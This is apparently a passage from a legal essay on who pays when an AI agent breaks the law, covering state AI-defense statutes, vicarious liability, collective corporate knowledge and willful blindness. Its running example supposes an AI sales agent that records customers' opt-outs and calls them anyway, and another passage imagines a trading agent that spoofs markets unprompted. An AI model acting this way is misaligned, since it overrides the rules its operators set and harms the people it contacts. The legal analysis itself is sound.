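Two states have barred defendants from blaming AI as a defense. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, it is no defense that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation". The ban covers anyone accused of breaking a law that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, including the state's telephone solicitation act. A companion criminal provision applies to a person who commits an offense with the aid of generative AI, or who "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" it to commit one.

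California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to civil suits over harm of any kind. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it could apply to the developer, the vendor and the lender. None of them may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. The lender, for example, could blame the vendor for building an agent that ignored opt-outs.

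Both statutes probably change less than their wording suggests. If a program is only a tool, "the AI did it" was never a good defense, and the statutes mainly save plaintiffs from having to argue the point. Neither statute creates a new violation or removes the need to prove knowledge or intent where the law requires it. Many of the deceptive practices listed in Utah's main consumer law are violations only if the company acted "knowingly or intentionally", and barring the AI defense does not prove that it did. A state also cannot change what a plaintiff must prove under the federal telephone statute.

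Petrin expects real gaps in liability to be rare and identifies only two. One is unforeseeable harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. The other arises when a rule requires intent or knowledge and no person behind the AI had it. The lender's other $10 million, which comes from the increase from $500 to $1,500 per call, may well fall into this second gap.

### Treating the algorithm as an employee

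Diamantis would close the gap by extending respondeat superior to software. Corporate law treats employees' conduct as the company's own because the company controls it and benefits from it, and *Algorithms Acting Badly* argues that both reasons apply equally to algorithms. Under the test proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022), a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it.

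The lender would probably meet the test. It set the goal, supplied the list, could stop the campaign and profited from the loans. If the agent recorded an opt-out before each call, the lender would be in the same position as an employer whose salesperson had written the note, and would owe up to $15 million. The vendor also had a good deal of control and earned a fee, so the agent might have two employers, as human workers sometimes do. That would make the outcome less predictable.

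If liability depends on control, operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs, as the legal scholar Matthew Oliver warned in a passage Kolt quotes. A lender might then prefer an agent that it cannot inspect or interrupt. California law avoids this problem for human employees. According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*, the employer is liable because its business "creates inevitable risks", regardless of control or fault. Diamantis could adopt that reasoning, or count the power to control an agent as control, even if the company doesn't use it. Dropping the control requirement altogether would go too far, because the lender also benefits from the telephone network and should not be liable for it.

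Petrin objects on more technical grounds that even if the law recognized AI as an agent, a plaintiff would still have to show that the software met every element of a wrong and stayed within its assigned tasks. The calls themselves are easy to prove. Knowledge is harder, because an agent's written reasoning does not prove what led to its choice. In earlier work, Diamantis proposed inferring a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether software or people caused them. Ten thousand calls to people on an opt-out list would form such a pattern, but so would the same calls caused by a broken link to the list.

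Desai and Riedl object to applying agency law directly to software. They would use it to set goals for engineers, rather than to steer an AI agent with incentives and penalties as one would a human. The engineers would train the agent to observe duties such as loyalty and would limit what it can do through its connections to other software. This is good engineering advice, and a lender that blocked every number on the opt-out list would have had no case to defend. But it doesn't settle who pays when a company hasn't installed the block. Diamantis would penalize the company, which does respond to incentives.

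*Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria that any such scheme should satisfy, including just outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption, and concludes that most available models fail to meet them. No US legislature has adopted the employment model, and a judge who wanted to adopt it would have to depart from the Restatement.

### Judging AI by objective standards

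Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that current AI has no intentions in the human sense. Rules that depend on intention could therefore give its users immunity. They propose that the law should presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, they would hold the people and companies behind an AI to a standard of reasonable care. They want to prevent anyone from getting "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human with software.

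Ayres and Balkin argue that software does not need the protection that mental-state requirements give people. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making online threats had understood that they were threatening. The Court feared that without this requirement, people would be frightened out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin say this concern does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

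The weak point is that the company pays, not the software, and an objective rule may well discourage the people who run the company from lawful uses of AI. Knowledge requirements also help grade punishment. Congress reserved the $1,500 award for callers who broke the law willfully or knowingly, presumably because they deserve a harsher penalty than careless callers. If reasonable care became the test for AI, a lender that carelessly used software could owe $15 million, while a lender whose human staff were equally careless would owe $5 million. Ayres and Balkin set out to stop companies from gaining by switching to AI, but on this reading their rule would penalize the switch. The number of calls software can make may justify that penalty, but it needs a separate argument.

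Ayres and Balkin's example from copyright law makes the result even less certain. Like the telephone statute, copyright law allows higher damages for willful violations, up to $150,000 per work. They write that a language model cannot infringe willfully because it has no intentions, and that courts should ask whether humans designed and used it reasonably. They don't say whether unreasonable use should trigger the higher damages. In any case, a court cannot simply read "willfully or knowingly" in the telephone statute as "unreasonably", so Congress would have to amend the statute.

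Gervais and Nay (2026) make a more recent and less sweeping proposal in *The Phantom Agent*. Courts would weigh several factors to decide, separately for each legal purpose, when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. A court could then count an agent's log as knowledge for tripling damages but not for a criminal conviction. The drawback is that the lender could not know in advance which purposes would qualify.

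### What the lender would owe

The theories lead to different results only on some facts. The table is based on a court that triples damages only if the caller knew the facts that made the call unlawful, and on an interpretation of Ayres and Balkin that allows tripled damages for unreasonable conduct.

| What happened at the lender | Agent as a tool (current law) | Diamantis | Ayres and Balkin |
|---|---|---|---|
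| Nobody gave the agent the opt-out list, and nobody noticed | $5 million | $5 million | Up to $15 million if a reasonable lender would have noticed |
| The agent logged each opt-out and called anyway, and nobody read the log | Probably $5 million | Up to $15 million | Up to $15 million if a reasonable lender would have checked the log |
| A manager read the log and let the calls continue | Up to $15 million | Up to $15 million | Up to $15 million |

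The unread log is the most likely of these situations to become common, if the experiments by Lee and colleagues are any guide. The case for the employment model is also strongest here, because it treats software and people alike, whereas under current law the lender is probably better off using software than a person.

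## Can a company know what no single employee knew?

Even if nobody at the lender read the agent's log, a court might use the doctrine of collective knowledge to treat the lender as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even if no one employee had put the facts together. US courts disagree about when this doctrine applies, and with AI agents some of the facts may never have reached any employee.

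### The bank and its good customer

Most arguments about the doctrine go back to *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 decision by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller between two and four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

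Prosecutors had to prove that the bank acted willfully, meaning that it knew of the reporting requirement and intended to disobey it. The trial judge told the jurors to combine what the employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The bank complained that this punished it for poor internal communication. The appeals court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide their work so finely that each employee may see only part of it.

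To find intent, the jurors had to find either that one employee willfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. To assess indifference, they were to look at how the bank informed its staff, checked on them and carried out its own policies. The judge did not tell them to add up the intent of different employees.

Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that the conviction rested on one employee's knowledge. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer". If so, ordinary respondeat superior explains the result, and the pooling instruction made no difference.

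This reading is probably too narrow. Murphy's choice explains only one of the 31 withdrawals, and the jury acquitted her. The appeals court also wrote that jurors could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure to ask whether they had to report a customer they suspected of being a bookie. So the bank's conviction required more than knowledge spread across employees, but it may not have required that any one employee be guilty.

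### Why intent is harder to add up

Crudo and Schalkwyk (2017), in *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*, explain that knowledge is mainly a matter of quantity, while intent is a matter of quality. Parts of a fact known to different employees can be combined into the whole fact, but combining their innocent purposes doesn't produce a guilty one. Nyquist and colleagues illustrate this with an employee who certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest, while a colleague unaware of the certificate knows of a conflict. Their combined knowledge gives the company knowledge that the certificate is false. But since neither employee meant to deceive anyone, it is hard to see how the company did.

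Courts have mostly respected this difference. Massachusetts allows prosecutors to pool employees' knowledge if the crime requires only knowledge, but not if it requires intent or recklessness. The main exceptions involve companies that neglected a regulatory duty. In 1974 a federal judge in Virginia found that a trucking company had willfully broken driver safety rules, because its employees collectively knew of the violations and the company did nothing about them.

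The lender would get little help from the rule against pooling intent, because knowledge is enough for the higher award under the telephone statute.

### Resistance in the courts

The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pool even employees' knowledge in a civil case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired SAIC to advise it on recycling radioactively contaminated material. SAIC had promised to avoid conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies in that business. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which makes a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim pay three times the government's losses. The trial judge told the jurors to combine what all employees knew "into one collective pool of information", and the resulting judgment against SAIC was about $6.5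 million.

The appeals court threw out that award. The instruction allowed jurors to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if nobody there knew about both the commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court considered this negligence "by another name". It did not accept that its ruling would let companies escape liability by keeping their departments apart. The False Claims Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so the government can still win by proving that a contractor's structure prevented it from learning the truth and that this amounted to either one.

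The lender would certainly cite this decision, since the telephone statute also triples damages. But part of the court's reasoning does not apply to that statute. The D.C. Circuit could safely reject pooling because Congress had already dealt with divided companies in its definition of knowledge, and the telephone statute has no such definition. If a court refused to pool employees' knowledge under the telephone statute, a lender that kept its sales staff away from the opt-out list would have less to fear than SAIC did, and the First Circuit's worry about divided companies would still apply.

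### The pipeline case

The Pacific Gas & Electric Company (PG&E) case is often cited as proof that a company can be guilty without a guilty employee. In September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and injuring 58. Prosecutors charged the company, but no individuals, with knowingly and willfully violating pipeline safety rules. They told the grand jury, which decides whether to indict, that the company could act willfully through the actions of all its employees.

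PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the indictment because of that instruction, but he refused in December 2015. According to Crudo and Schalkwyk, he reasoned that PG&E had a legal duty to follow the safety rules, and that it "willfully" disregarded that duty if its employees' knowledge showed a failure to carry it out. He added that prosecutors had not asked the grand jury to infer intent by combining innocent pieces of information.

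In August 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of five safety violations and of obstructing the investigation. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016), the government won without proving that any particular employee had a guilty mind. Solow, in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, calls it the first conviction of a company in decades on a theory of collective intent.

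However, the trial jury seems to have received a stricter instruction than the grand jury. Nyquist and colleagues report that the judge told the trial jurors they could find willfulness only if a particular employee had acted willfully. Solow instead writes that, under the trial instruction, a legal duty could establish willfulness. Nyquist and colleagues are more convincing because they cite the judge's order and the instruction number, while Solow's description resembles the earlier ruling on the indictment. The jurors did not have to name that employee, which may be why commentators concluded that no single employee had acted willfully.

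The Justice Department said that PG&E knew its pipeline records were inaccurate or incomplete and failed to fix them. The case therefore involved more than a failure to communicate, and it is weak authority for convicting a company whose employees each knew only part of the facts, and not enough to be guilty themselves.

### The Justice Department steps back

Federal prosecutors are now less likely to test the doctrine. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who then headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that enforcement of the foreign bribery statute should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". That December, he and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche extended the point to companies generally, saying that prosecutors should usually seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual.

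In March 2026, Nyquist and colleagues treated these remarks as a statement of priorities that a later administration could reverse before the deadline for bringing charges. Galeotti acknowledged that there may be exceptions. Prosecutors could also argue that a company's own policies show a guilty state of mind, which would keep most of the idea without using the word "collective".

None of this matters much to the lender, because the people its agent called would sue for damages themselves, and the department's policy does not bind them or the states. It matters more for crimes such as computer hacking, which private plaintiffs cannot prosecute.

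### Who knew what at the lender

How far the collective knowledge doctrine reaches an AI agent depends on what the lender's employees knew. Suppose first that a compliance officer wrote the opt-out rule into the agent's prompt, and that the agent logged each customer's opt-out and then called anyway. The officer knew the rule, but no employee knew that the agent was breaking it. Even a court that follows *Bank of New England* and combines the employees' knowledge would therefore have to count the log too in order to find that the lender knew of the violation.

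A true case of collective knowledge arises when two employees each know half of the facts. The sales manager knows that the agent will phone everyone on the customer list, and a clerk in another department knows that 10,000 of those people opted out. A court following the First Circuit could hold that the lender knew it would call people who had opted out, while a court following the D.C. Circuit would want proof that one person knew both facts.

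Exactly what the manager knew matters here. If the manager set only a sales target and the agent chose whom to phone, neither employee knew who would get a call. On a human sales team, the salesperson who dialed would usually know the number. When an agent places the call, there is no salesperson whose knowledge could be combined with that of the other employees.

In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott proposes a middle course of pooling employees' knowledge only if the company's system for regulating itself was too crude for what the law required. In Elliott's example, a tax preparer files a false return because the one employee who knew the truth was out sick. The company should escape liability if its normal procedures would have caught the error. Under this test, employees' knowledge would be pooled against a lender that had never connected its opt-out list to the agent, but not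 against a lender whose working connection failed for an hour.

The test makes sense for AI agents because it depends on something a court can examine. It fits *Bank of New England* less well. Elliott describes the withdrawals as spread among several tellers, none of whom saw the total. But according to the opinion, McDonough went to a single teller each time, and the branch manual required staff to add multiple transactions together. The bank had an adequate written rule and did not follow it, so the test would have to cover how a company's controls work in practice, as Elliott says it should.

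The third possibility is that the vendor's engineers know the AI agent sometimes ignores opt-outs, but the lender does not. Collective knowledge would not normally make the lender responsible for what the engineers know, because it combines only what people within one company know. A court could still attribute the vendor's knowledge to the lender if the vendor was the lender's legal agent, as Dish's retailers were for Dish. Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows if the information is material to the agent's duties. Even then, knowing that a product sometimes fails is different from knowing that it is about to call a particular person who opted out.

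### Facts that exist only in software

The best argument against counting the log as company knowledge comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official sued the newspaper over errors in an advertisement. The paper's files contained stories that contradicted the ad, but the people who accepted it had not checked them. The Court held that "the mere presence of the stories in the files" did not establish that the newspaper knew of the errors, because the required state of mind had to exist in the people responsible for publishing the ad.

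Solow treats this as a rejection of collective knowledge, but the passage fits the lender's log even better, because it concerns facts held in files, as the log's would be, rather than facts that different employees remembered. However, the Court was protecting criticism of public officials, for which the First Amendment requires an especially strict standard. Sales calls about loans have no similar claim to protection.

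Commercial law is stricter. Nearly every US state has adopted some form of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under the Code, information that an organization receives takes effect for a particular transaction, at the latest, when it would have reached the person in charge of that transaction if the organization had exercised due diligence. A judge could borrow this rule to count an unread log as company knowledge. But the Code governs matters such as sales and bank deposits, and a due diligence test would treat carelessness as knowledge, which was the D.C. Circuit's objection.

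The wording of the doctrine also favors the lender. The jury instruction in *Bank of New England* covered what "all of the employees know within the scope of their employment". Software is not an employee under current law, even if it writes about the opt-out rule in its reasoning. The court did rely on documents, but they helped to prove what people knew. The bank had sent one of them, a memo on reportable transactions, to its branch managers and head tellers.

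A fact that exists only in the agent's log probably does not count as the lender's knowledge until an employee reads the entry or receives an alert about it. A plaintiff can still use the unread log as evidence of what the lender could have found out, which bears on negligence and on whether anyone deliberately avoided looking.

### Intent through the person who orders the program

If a rule requires intent, prosecutors can look for it in the person who commissioned the software. The clearest example is *United States v. Coscia* (2017), decided by the federal appeals court in Chicago. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, had a programmer write software that placed small orders he wanted to fill and much larger orders on the other side of the market. The large orders moved prices in his favor, and the software canceled them within milliseconds. This is spoofing, which a federal statute defines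 as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution.

The court upheld Coscia's conviction even though no human decided on any individual order. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy", and the software was designed to cancel the large orders as soon as one of them began to fill.

Coscia chose the unlawful method himself, and the program carried it out. A manager who asked the vendor to switch off the opt-out check would be in much the same position, but one who told the agent to increase loan sales would not, because that instruction leaves the method open. Likewise, if a trading firm told an AI agent to maximize profits and the agent began spoofing without any suggestion from a human, prosecutors would have no one to charge under *Coscia* unless somebody at the firm noticed what the agent was doing and let it continue.

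### Proposals to count what software holds

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, would measure a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably it can find something out. The premise is that a company's databases and AI systems are part of how it thinks, much as a notebook can be part of a forgetful person's memory. For each way of establishing a fact, Perrier calculates a score between 0 and 1:

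*score = (1 − e) ÷ (1 + t/r)*

Here *t* is the time the search takes, *r* is a reference time that suits the context, and *e* is the probability that the search goes wrong at some stage. The company gets the score of its best available method. If that score is above a threshold, the company counts as having the capacity to know the fact.

Suppose the reference time is one eight-hour working day. Software that matches the lender's call log against its opt-out list in one minute, with a 1% chance of error, scores 0.99. If the lender had only recordings of 10,000 calls, and staff needed three minutes to listen to each, the search would take 500 hours and score 0.016. The formula reflects a real difference, since ignorance is much harder to excuse when one minute of computing would have ended it.

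But a high score would not settle whether the lender owes $1,500 per call. Perrier treats a company as having actual knowledge only if it has run the search. A company that could have run it and didn't has only constructive knowledge, meaning it ought to have known. Constructive knowledge is probably not enough for the higher award, since the D.C. Circuit rejected "loose constructive knowledge" even under a statute that defines knowledge more broadly.

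The measure also needs work. Perrier leaves the thresholds to later research, although they decide every case. One of the worked examples also seems mistaken. In it, a reliable test finds too many failures in a medical device, and Perrier concludes that the score is low for that reason. But the formula has no term for a test's result, so a quick and reliable test scores high whether the result is good or bad.

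Under this statute, the proposal could also reward bad record-keeping, because better search tools can only raise a company's score. A lender with a complete, searchable log would know more than one that kept no log. Perrier would treat a company with poor systems as negligent, but negligence adds nothing to the $500 the lender already owes without fault.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI's behavior as evidence about the people behind it, without making the AI a legal person. Courts would examine how strongly the AI pursued a goal as a proxy for intent, how it predicted consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A diagram of who influenced what would then help courts divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

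This approach would help decide who was careless. If the voice agent had no opt-out check, a court could ask whether the vendor left it out or the lender turned it off. The approach is weaker as proof of intent or knowledge. An agent that ignored every recorded opt-out was evidently pursuing sales, but that doesn't show that anyone at the lender wanted the unlawful calls or knew about them. Courts can already hear this kind of evidence, but they should be wary of accepting it in place of a person's actual intent or knowledge.

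### $500 or $1,500 a call?

In the running example, the lender would probably owe $500 per call, or $5 million. If the only complete record of the violations is an unread log, there is no human knowledge to combine. A plaintiff with evidence about the manager and the clerk would have a better chance at $1,500 per call, but the court would have to extend *Bank of New England* to a civil suit for triple damages, and the D.C. Circuit's decision is a strong argument against doing so.

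The lender could still owe increased damages in a court that requires only that it meant to place the calls, because it launched the campaign deliberately. But the judge might decide that an honest mistake does not deserve the increase.

The lender's position would get much worse once any employee found out. Suppose a technician realizes after 2,000 of the calls that nobody has connected the opt-out list, and the campaign continues. The lender would owe $1 million for the first 2,000 calls and up to $12 million for the other 8,000. The plaintiffs would not need the collective knowledge doctrine to recover the larger amount.

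## When does choosing not to look count as knowing?

Not having read the log protects the lender from the higher award only if nobody avoided reading it on purpose. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, if a person deliberately avoids confirming a probable fact, US courts treat them as knowing it. A company that uses an AI agent has many chances to do this, because it decides what the log records, whether to test the agent and who sees the test results.

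The Supreme Court set out the test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) (full text on FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything but its cosmetic features and sold the copies for the US market. It hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and cleared the product. Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, and SEB had no direct evidence that it knew.

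The Court held that willful blindness was enough. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Pentalpha's chief executive, who held US patents himself, knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. The Court could see no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

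Justice Kennedy wrote in dissent that "willful blindness is not knowledge", since a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because jurors can infer actual knowledge from the same evidence. The disagreement probably matters little for the lender, because a manager who tells staff not to look at the call log has given the plaintiffs good evidence on either view. *Global-Tech* was a civil suit, so a court would probably also apply the doctrine to the telephone statute's "willfully or knowingly".

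### Why recklessness is not enough

The Supreme Court set the standard above recklessness and negligence. The appeals court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but the Supreme Court rejected that test because it required neither a high probability nor any active effort to stay ignorant.

A person can be reckless without avoiding the facts. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large dogs that had threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. She ignored advice to muzzle them, and they killed a neighbor. A California jury convicted her of murder, and the state's supreme court later held that the charge required awareness that her conduct endangered someone's life. Knoller knew the danger and went ahead, as would a lender that knows its agent is unreliable and launches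 it anyway. The lender would be reckless, but the higher award under the telephone statute probably requires more than recklessness.

The False Claims Act, the statute in the SAIC case, is less demanding because it counts reckless disregard as knowledge. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of reporting their full retail prices as their "usual and customary" prices while selling many drugs at a discount. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that what a reasonable company could have thought did not matter if the chains themselves had believed their claims were false.

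*SuperValu* defines deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to find out whether it is. A substantial risk is presumably a lower threshold than the high probability that *Global-Tech* requires. A company whose agent files Medicare claims is therefore more exposed than a lender whose agent makes sales calls, even if both skipped the same test.

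The emphasis on actual belief can help or hurt a company. If the lender's staff honestly thought the agent was honoring opt-outs, they were not willfully blind, even if the belief was unreasonable. But if they thought it was ignoring opt-outs, expert testimony that a reasonable lender would have trusted the agent would not protect them. Because the Court looks at what the defendant thought when it acted, emails from the week before launch are stronger evidence than explanations written after the lawsuit.

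### Knowledge that a regulator may presume

The Federal Trade Commission can win civil penalties without proving what anyone believed. Its telemarketing rule also bans calls to people who have asked a seller not to call, and it applies to the lender unless the lender is a bank. To win penalties, the FTC must show actual knowledge or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The test for implied knowledge is whether a reasonable person would have known of the rule and that the conduct violated it. Courts still quote this test from a 1996 appeals court decision, *United States v. Nat'l Fin. Servs., Inc* (summarized on Go Syfert).

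Judge Brennan (2025), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Day Pacer LLC*, applied this standard to two companies that found potential students for for-profit colleges. They bought people's contact details, mostly from job-search websites, phoned them, and sold the colleges the details of anyone interested in further study. Between 2014 and 2019 they made about 3.7 million calls to numbers on the national Do Not Call Registry. The managers said they had believed the rule did not cover intermediaries. Brennan accepted that this might disprove actual knowledge, but the companies were still liable. One of their contracts had told contractors to obey the rule, and the managers admitted knowing that the very similar telephone statute applied to them.

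The companies had mainly pleaded ignorance of the law, whereas the lender would plead ignorance of the facts. But Brennan's treatment of one company's president suggests that this difference would not help the lender much. Even if he had not known about all the complaints and lawsuits, he should have, as the head of a telemarketing business. By the same reasoning, a lender that automates 10,000 sales calls should probably know whether its software checks for opt-outs.

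According to the National Law Review, the FTC raised the maximum penalty to $53,088 per violation in January 2025, or about $531 million for the lender's calls. Judges award far less because they must consider culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. The trial judge in *Day Pacer* had imposed $28.6 million, or roughly $7 per call, for about 4.2 million calls, including those that partner firms had passed on. The appeals court sent even that amount back because the judge had not considered all the required factors.

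### Four ways of not finding out

Under the stricter *Global-Tech* test, the outcome depends on why the lender failed to learn that its agent was calling people who had opted out.

| What the lender did | Likely finding | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the agent | Negligence | A message saying that a test would only turn up problems |
| Canceled a test after a warning | Willful blindness, if whoever canceled it believed the warning | A reason recorded at the time, such as a better test elsewhere |
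| Tested the agent and shelved a bad result | Actual knowledge of the defect, if a responsible employee read the result | A repair that staff honestly thought had worked |
| Switched off the logs or kept them apart | Negligence, or willful blindness if someone wanted to hide a suspected pattern | The date of the change, who requested it and why |

A lender that never tests usually has no particular belief about what a test would find. It is less clear whether an omission can ever be a "deliberate action". The Court criticized the appeals court for not requiring active efforts, but it also cited, as consistent with its own standard, a decision in which the defendant had "intentionally failed to investigate" after strong signs of crime. The criticism and the citation can be reconciled if a decision not to test counts when suspicion prompted it, though in most companies that skip testing, nobody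 will have made such a decision.

Perrier would make the finding easier, arguing that a company deliberately chooses to stay ignorant when it skips a quick, inexpensive query or the standard checks on an AI system. Innocent explanations are less plausible when a check is easy. A lender that could have compared its call log with its opt-out list in one minute can hardly claim it lacked the time. But the ease of a check helps show only that the company avoided the facts deliberately. It doesn't show that the company believed a violation was highly probable, since people often skip easy checks because they expect to find nothing.

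The canceled test is closest to what Pentalpha did. Suppose an engineer warns the sales manager that the agent seems to ignore opt-outs, and the manager cancels next week's test and launches the campaign. If the manager believed the warning and had no other reason to cancel, he meets both requirements for willful blindness. The case is harder if the engineer held the belief and a finance officer, unaware of it, canceled the test to save money. Neither was willfully blind, so a plaintiff would have to combine one person's belief with another's act, which is even more ambitious than pooling what employees know.

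The willful blindness doctrine may be unnecessary when a company has shelved a test result. If the trial agent called every opted-out customer and the manager read the report, the manager knew what would happen. If the manager didn't open the report because a colleague had said the results were bad, that is willful blindness. If nobody opened it because its recipient had left the company, that suggests negligence.

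Logs are the most ambiguous case, because companies have good reasons to limit them. Call recordings contain personal data and are expensive to store, and a vendor may have switched off detailed logging by default. A lender would struggle to rely on those reasons if it turned off logging the day after a lawyer mentioned opt-outs, or if it put the call log and the opt-out list in separate systems so that no employee could compare them. Once the lender expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and a court can sanction it separately for deleting them.

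The U.S. Court of International Trade has accepted that circumstantial evidence can establish deliberate ignorance, so plaintiffs don't need an email in which the company admits its motive for not looking, and they rarely find one. For an AI agent, this evidence would include the test schedule, the history of changes to its settings and the list of people who opened each report. Software records all of these automatically, so a company that avoided looking may find it hard to hide that it did.

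### Can published violation rates prove belief?

A plaintiff might argue that after the 2026 experiments, every company that deploys an agent believes there is a high probability of violations. The argument probably fails if the published rates are the only evidence, because the plaintiff must show that someone at the lender read them and believed they applied to its own agent. The rates vary so much between models and tasks that an honest reader could easily doubt that they apply.

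The outcome also depends on which fact must be highly probable. Suppose again that the lender's agent errs at random and calls 0.8% of the people who opted out. It is almost certain to call someone it should not, but the chance that it will call any particular person on the opt-out list is only 0.8%. The telephone statute awards damages for each call, which favors the lender's argument that it did not believe any particular call was probably unlawful. A plaintiff would reply that the lender knew the campaign as a whole would break the law. *Global-Tech* does not settle the point, because that case involved only one patent.

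The failed prosecution of FedEx suggests how courts may treat general warnings. Prosecutors charged the company in 2014 with conspiring to distribute drugs by shipping packages for illegal online pharmacies. Just Security reports that, according to the indictment, officials had repeatedly told FedEx such pharmacies were breaking the law. During the trial, the judge asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any of these pharmacies. Just after that request, four days into the trial, the government dropped the charges without explanation. The precedent is weak, partly because the charges required intent to further a crime. Still, a published benchmark is an even more general warning than the ones FedEx received.

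Published rates help a plaintiff more when someone has connected them to the company's own product. If a compliance officer circulates *Unfinished-Bench* with a note that the lender's agent uses the worst-performing model and that its opt-out rule is in a manual, a manager who then cancels the trial faces serious legal risk. Without such a note, the studies mainly support claims of negligence or implied knowledge, both of which depend on what a reasonable company would have found out.

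In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes strict liability, regardless of what the defendant believed, for people who use AI agents in ways that carry commonly known risks. He also proposes offenses based on intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Strict liability would make published rates much more important, since they could help establish which risks are commonly known. But it would also punish people who had never heard of those rates, which is hard to justify in criminal law.

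### When failing to test is the violation

Regulators often avoid these difficulties by treating the failure to test as part of the offense. In a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC (2023) alleged that the company had used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters without checking how accurate it was. One vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications, and Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested the product. It ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure the rate of false matches.

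Rite Aid's system went on to produce thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Company policy required staff to record how each alert turned out, but they did not do so for about two thirds of alerts over an eight-month period. The FTC concluded that Rite Aid therefore "had no way to track false positives".

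That resembles the lender's unread log, but the FTC did not have to prove willful blindness. It charged Rite Aid with an unfair practice, which requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Under the settlement the FTC announced, Rite Aid paid no fine, but it may not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and must delete the images and any algorithms built on them. In a statement published by Progressive Grocer, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and described the program as a pilot in a limited number of stores.

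Massachusetts brought a similar case against a real lender. Earnest Operations, a student loan company, used algorithms to decide who got a loan and on what terms. One of them used the average default rate at the applicant's college. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) alleges that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. *No AI Law?* (by the law firm Hudson Cook) reports that the state objected to Earnest's failure to test the effects of using the public default data, not to the use itself. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the default rate and regularly report its compliance to the state.

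In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, found that employees of Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, had recognized weaknesses in its trading models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, without admitting or denying the findings. The main charges required only negligence, but leaving a known weakness alone for four years goes well beyond carelessness.

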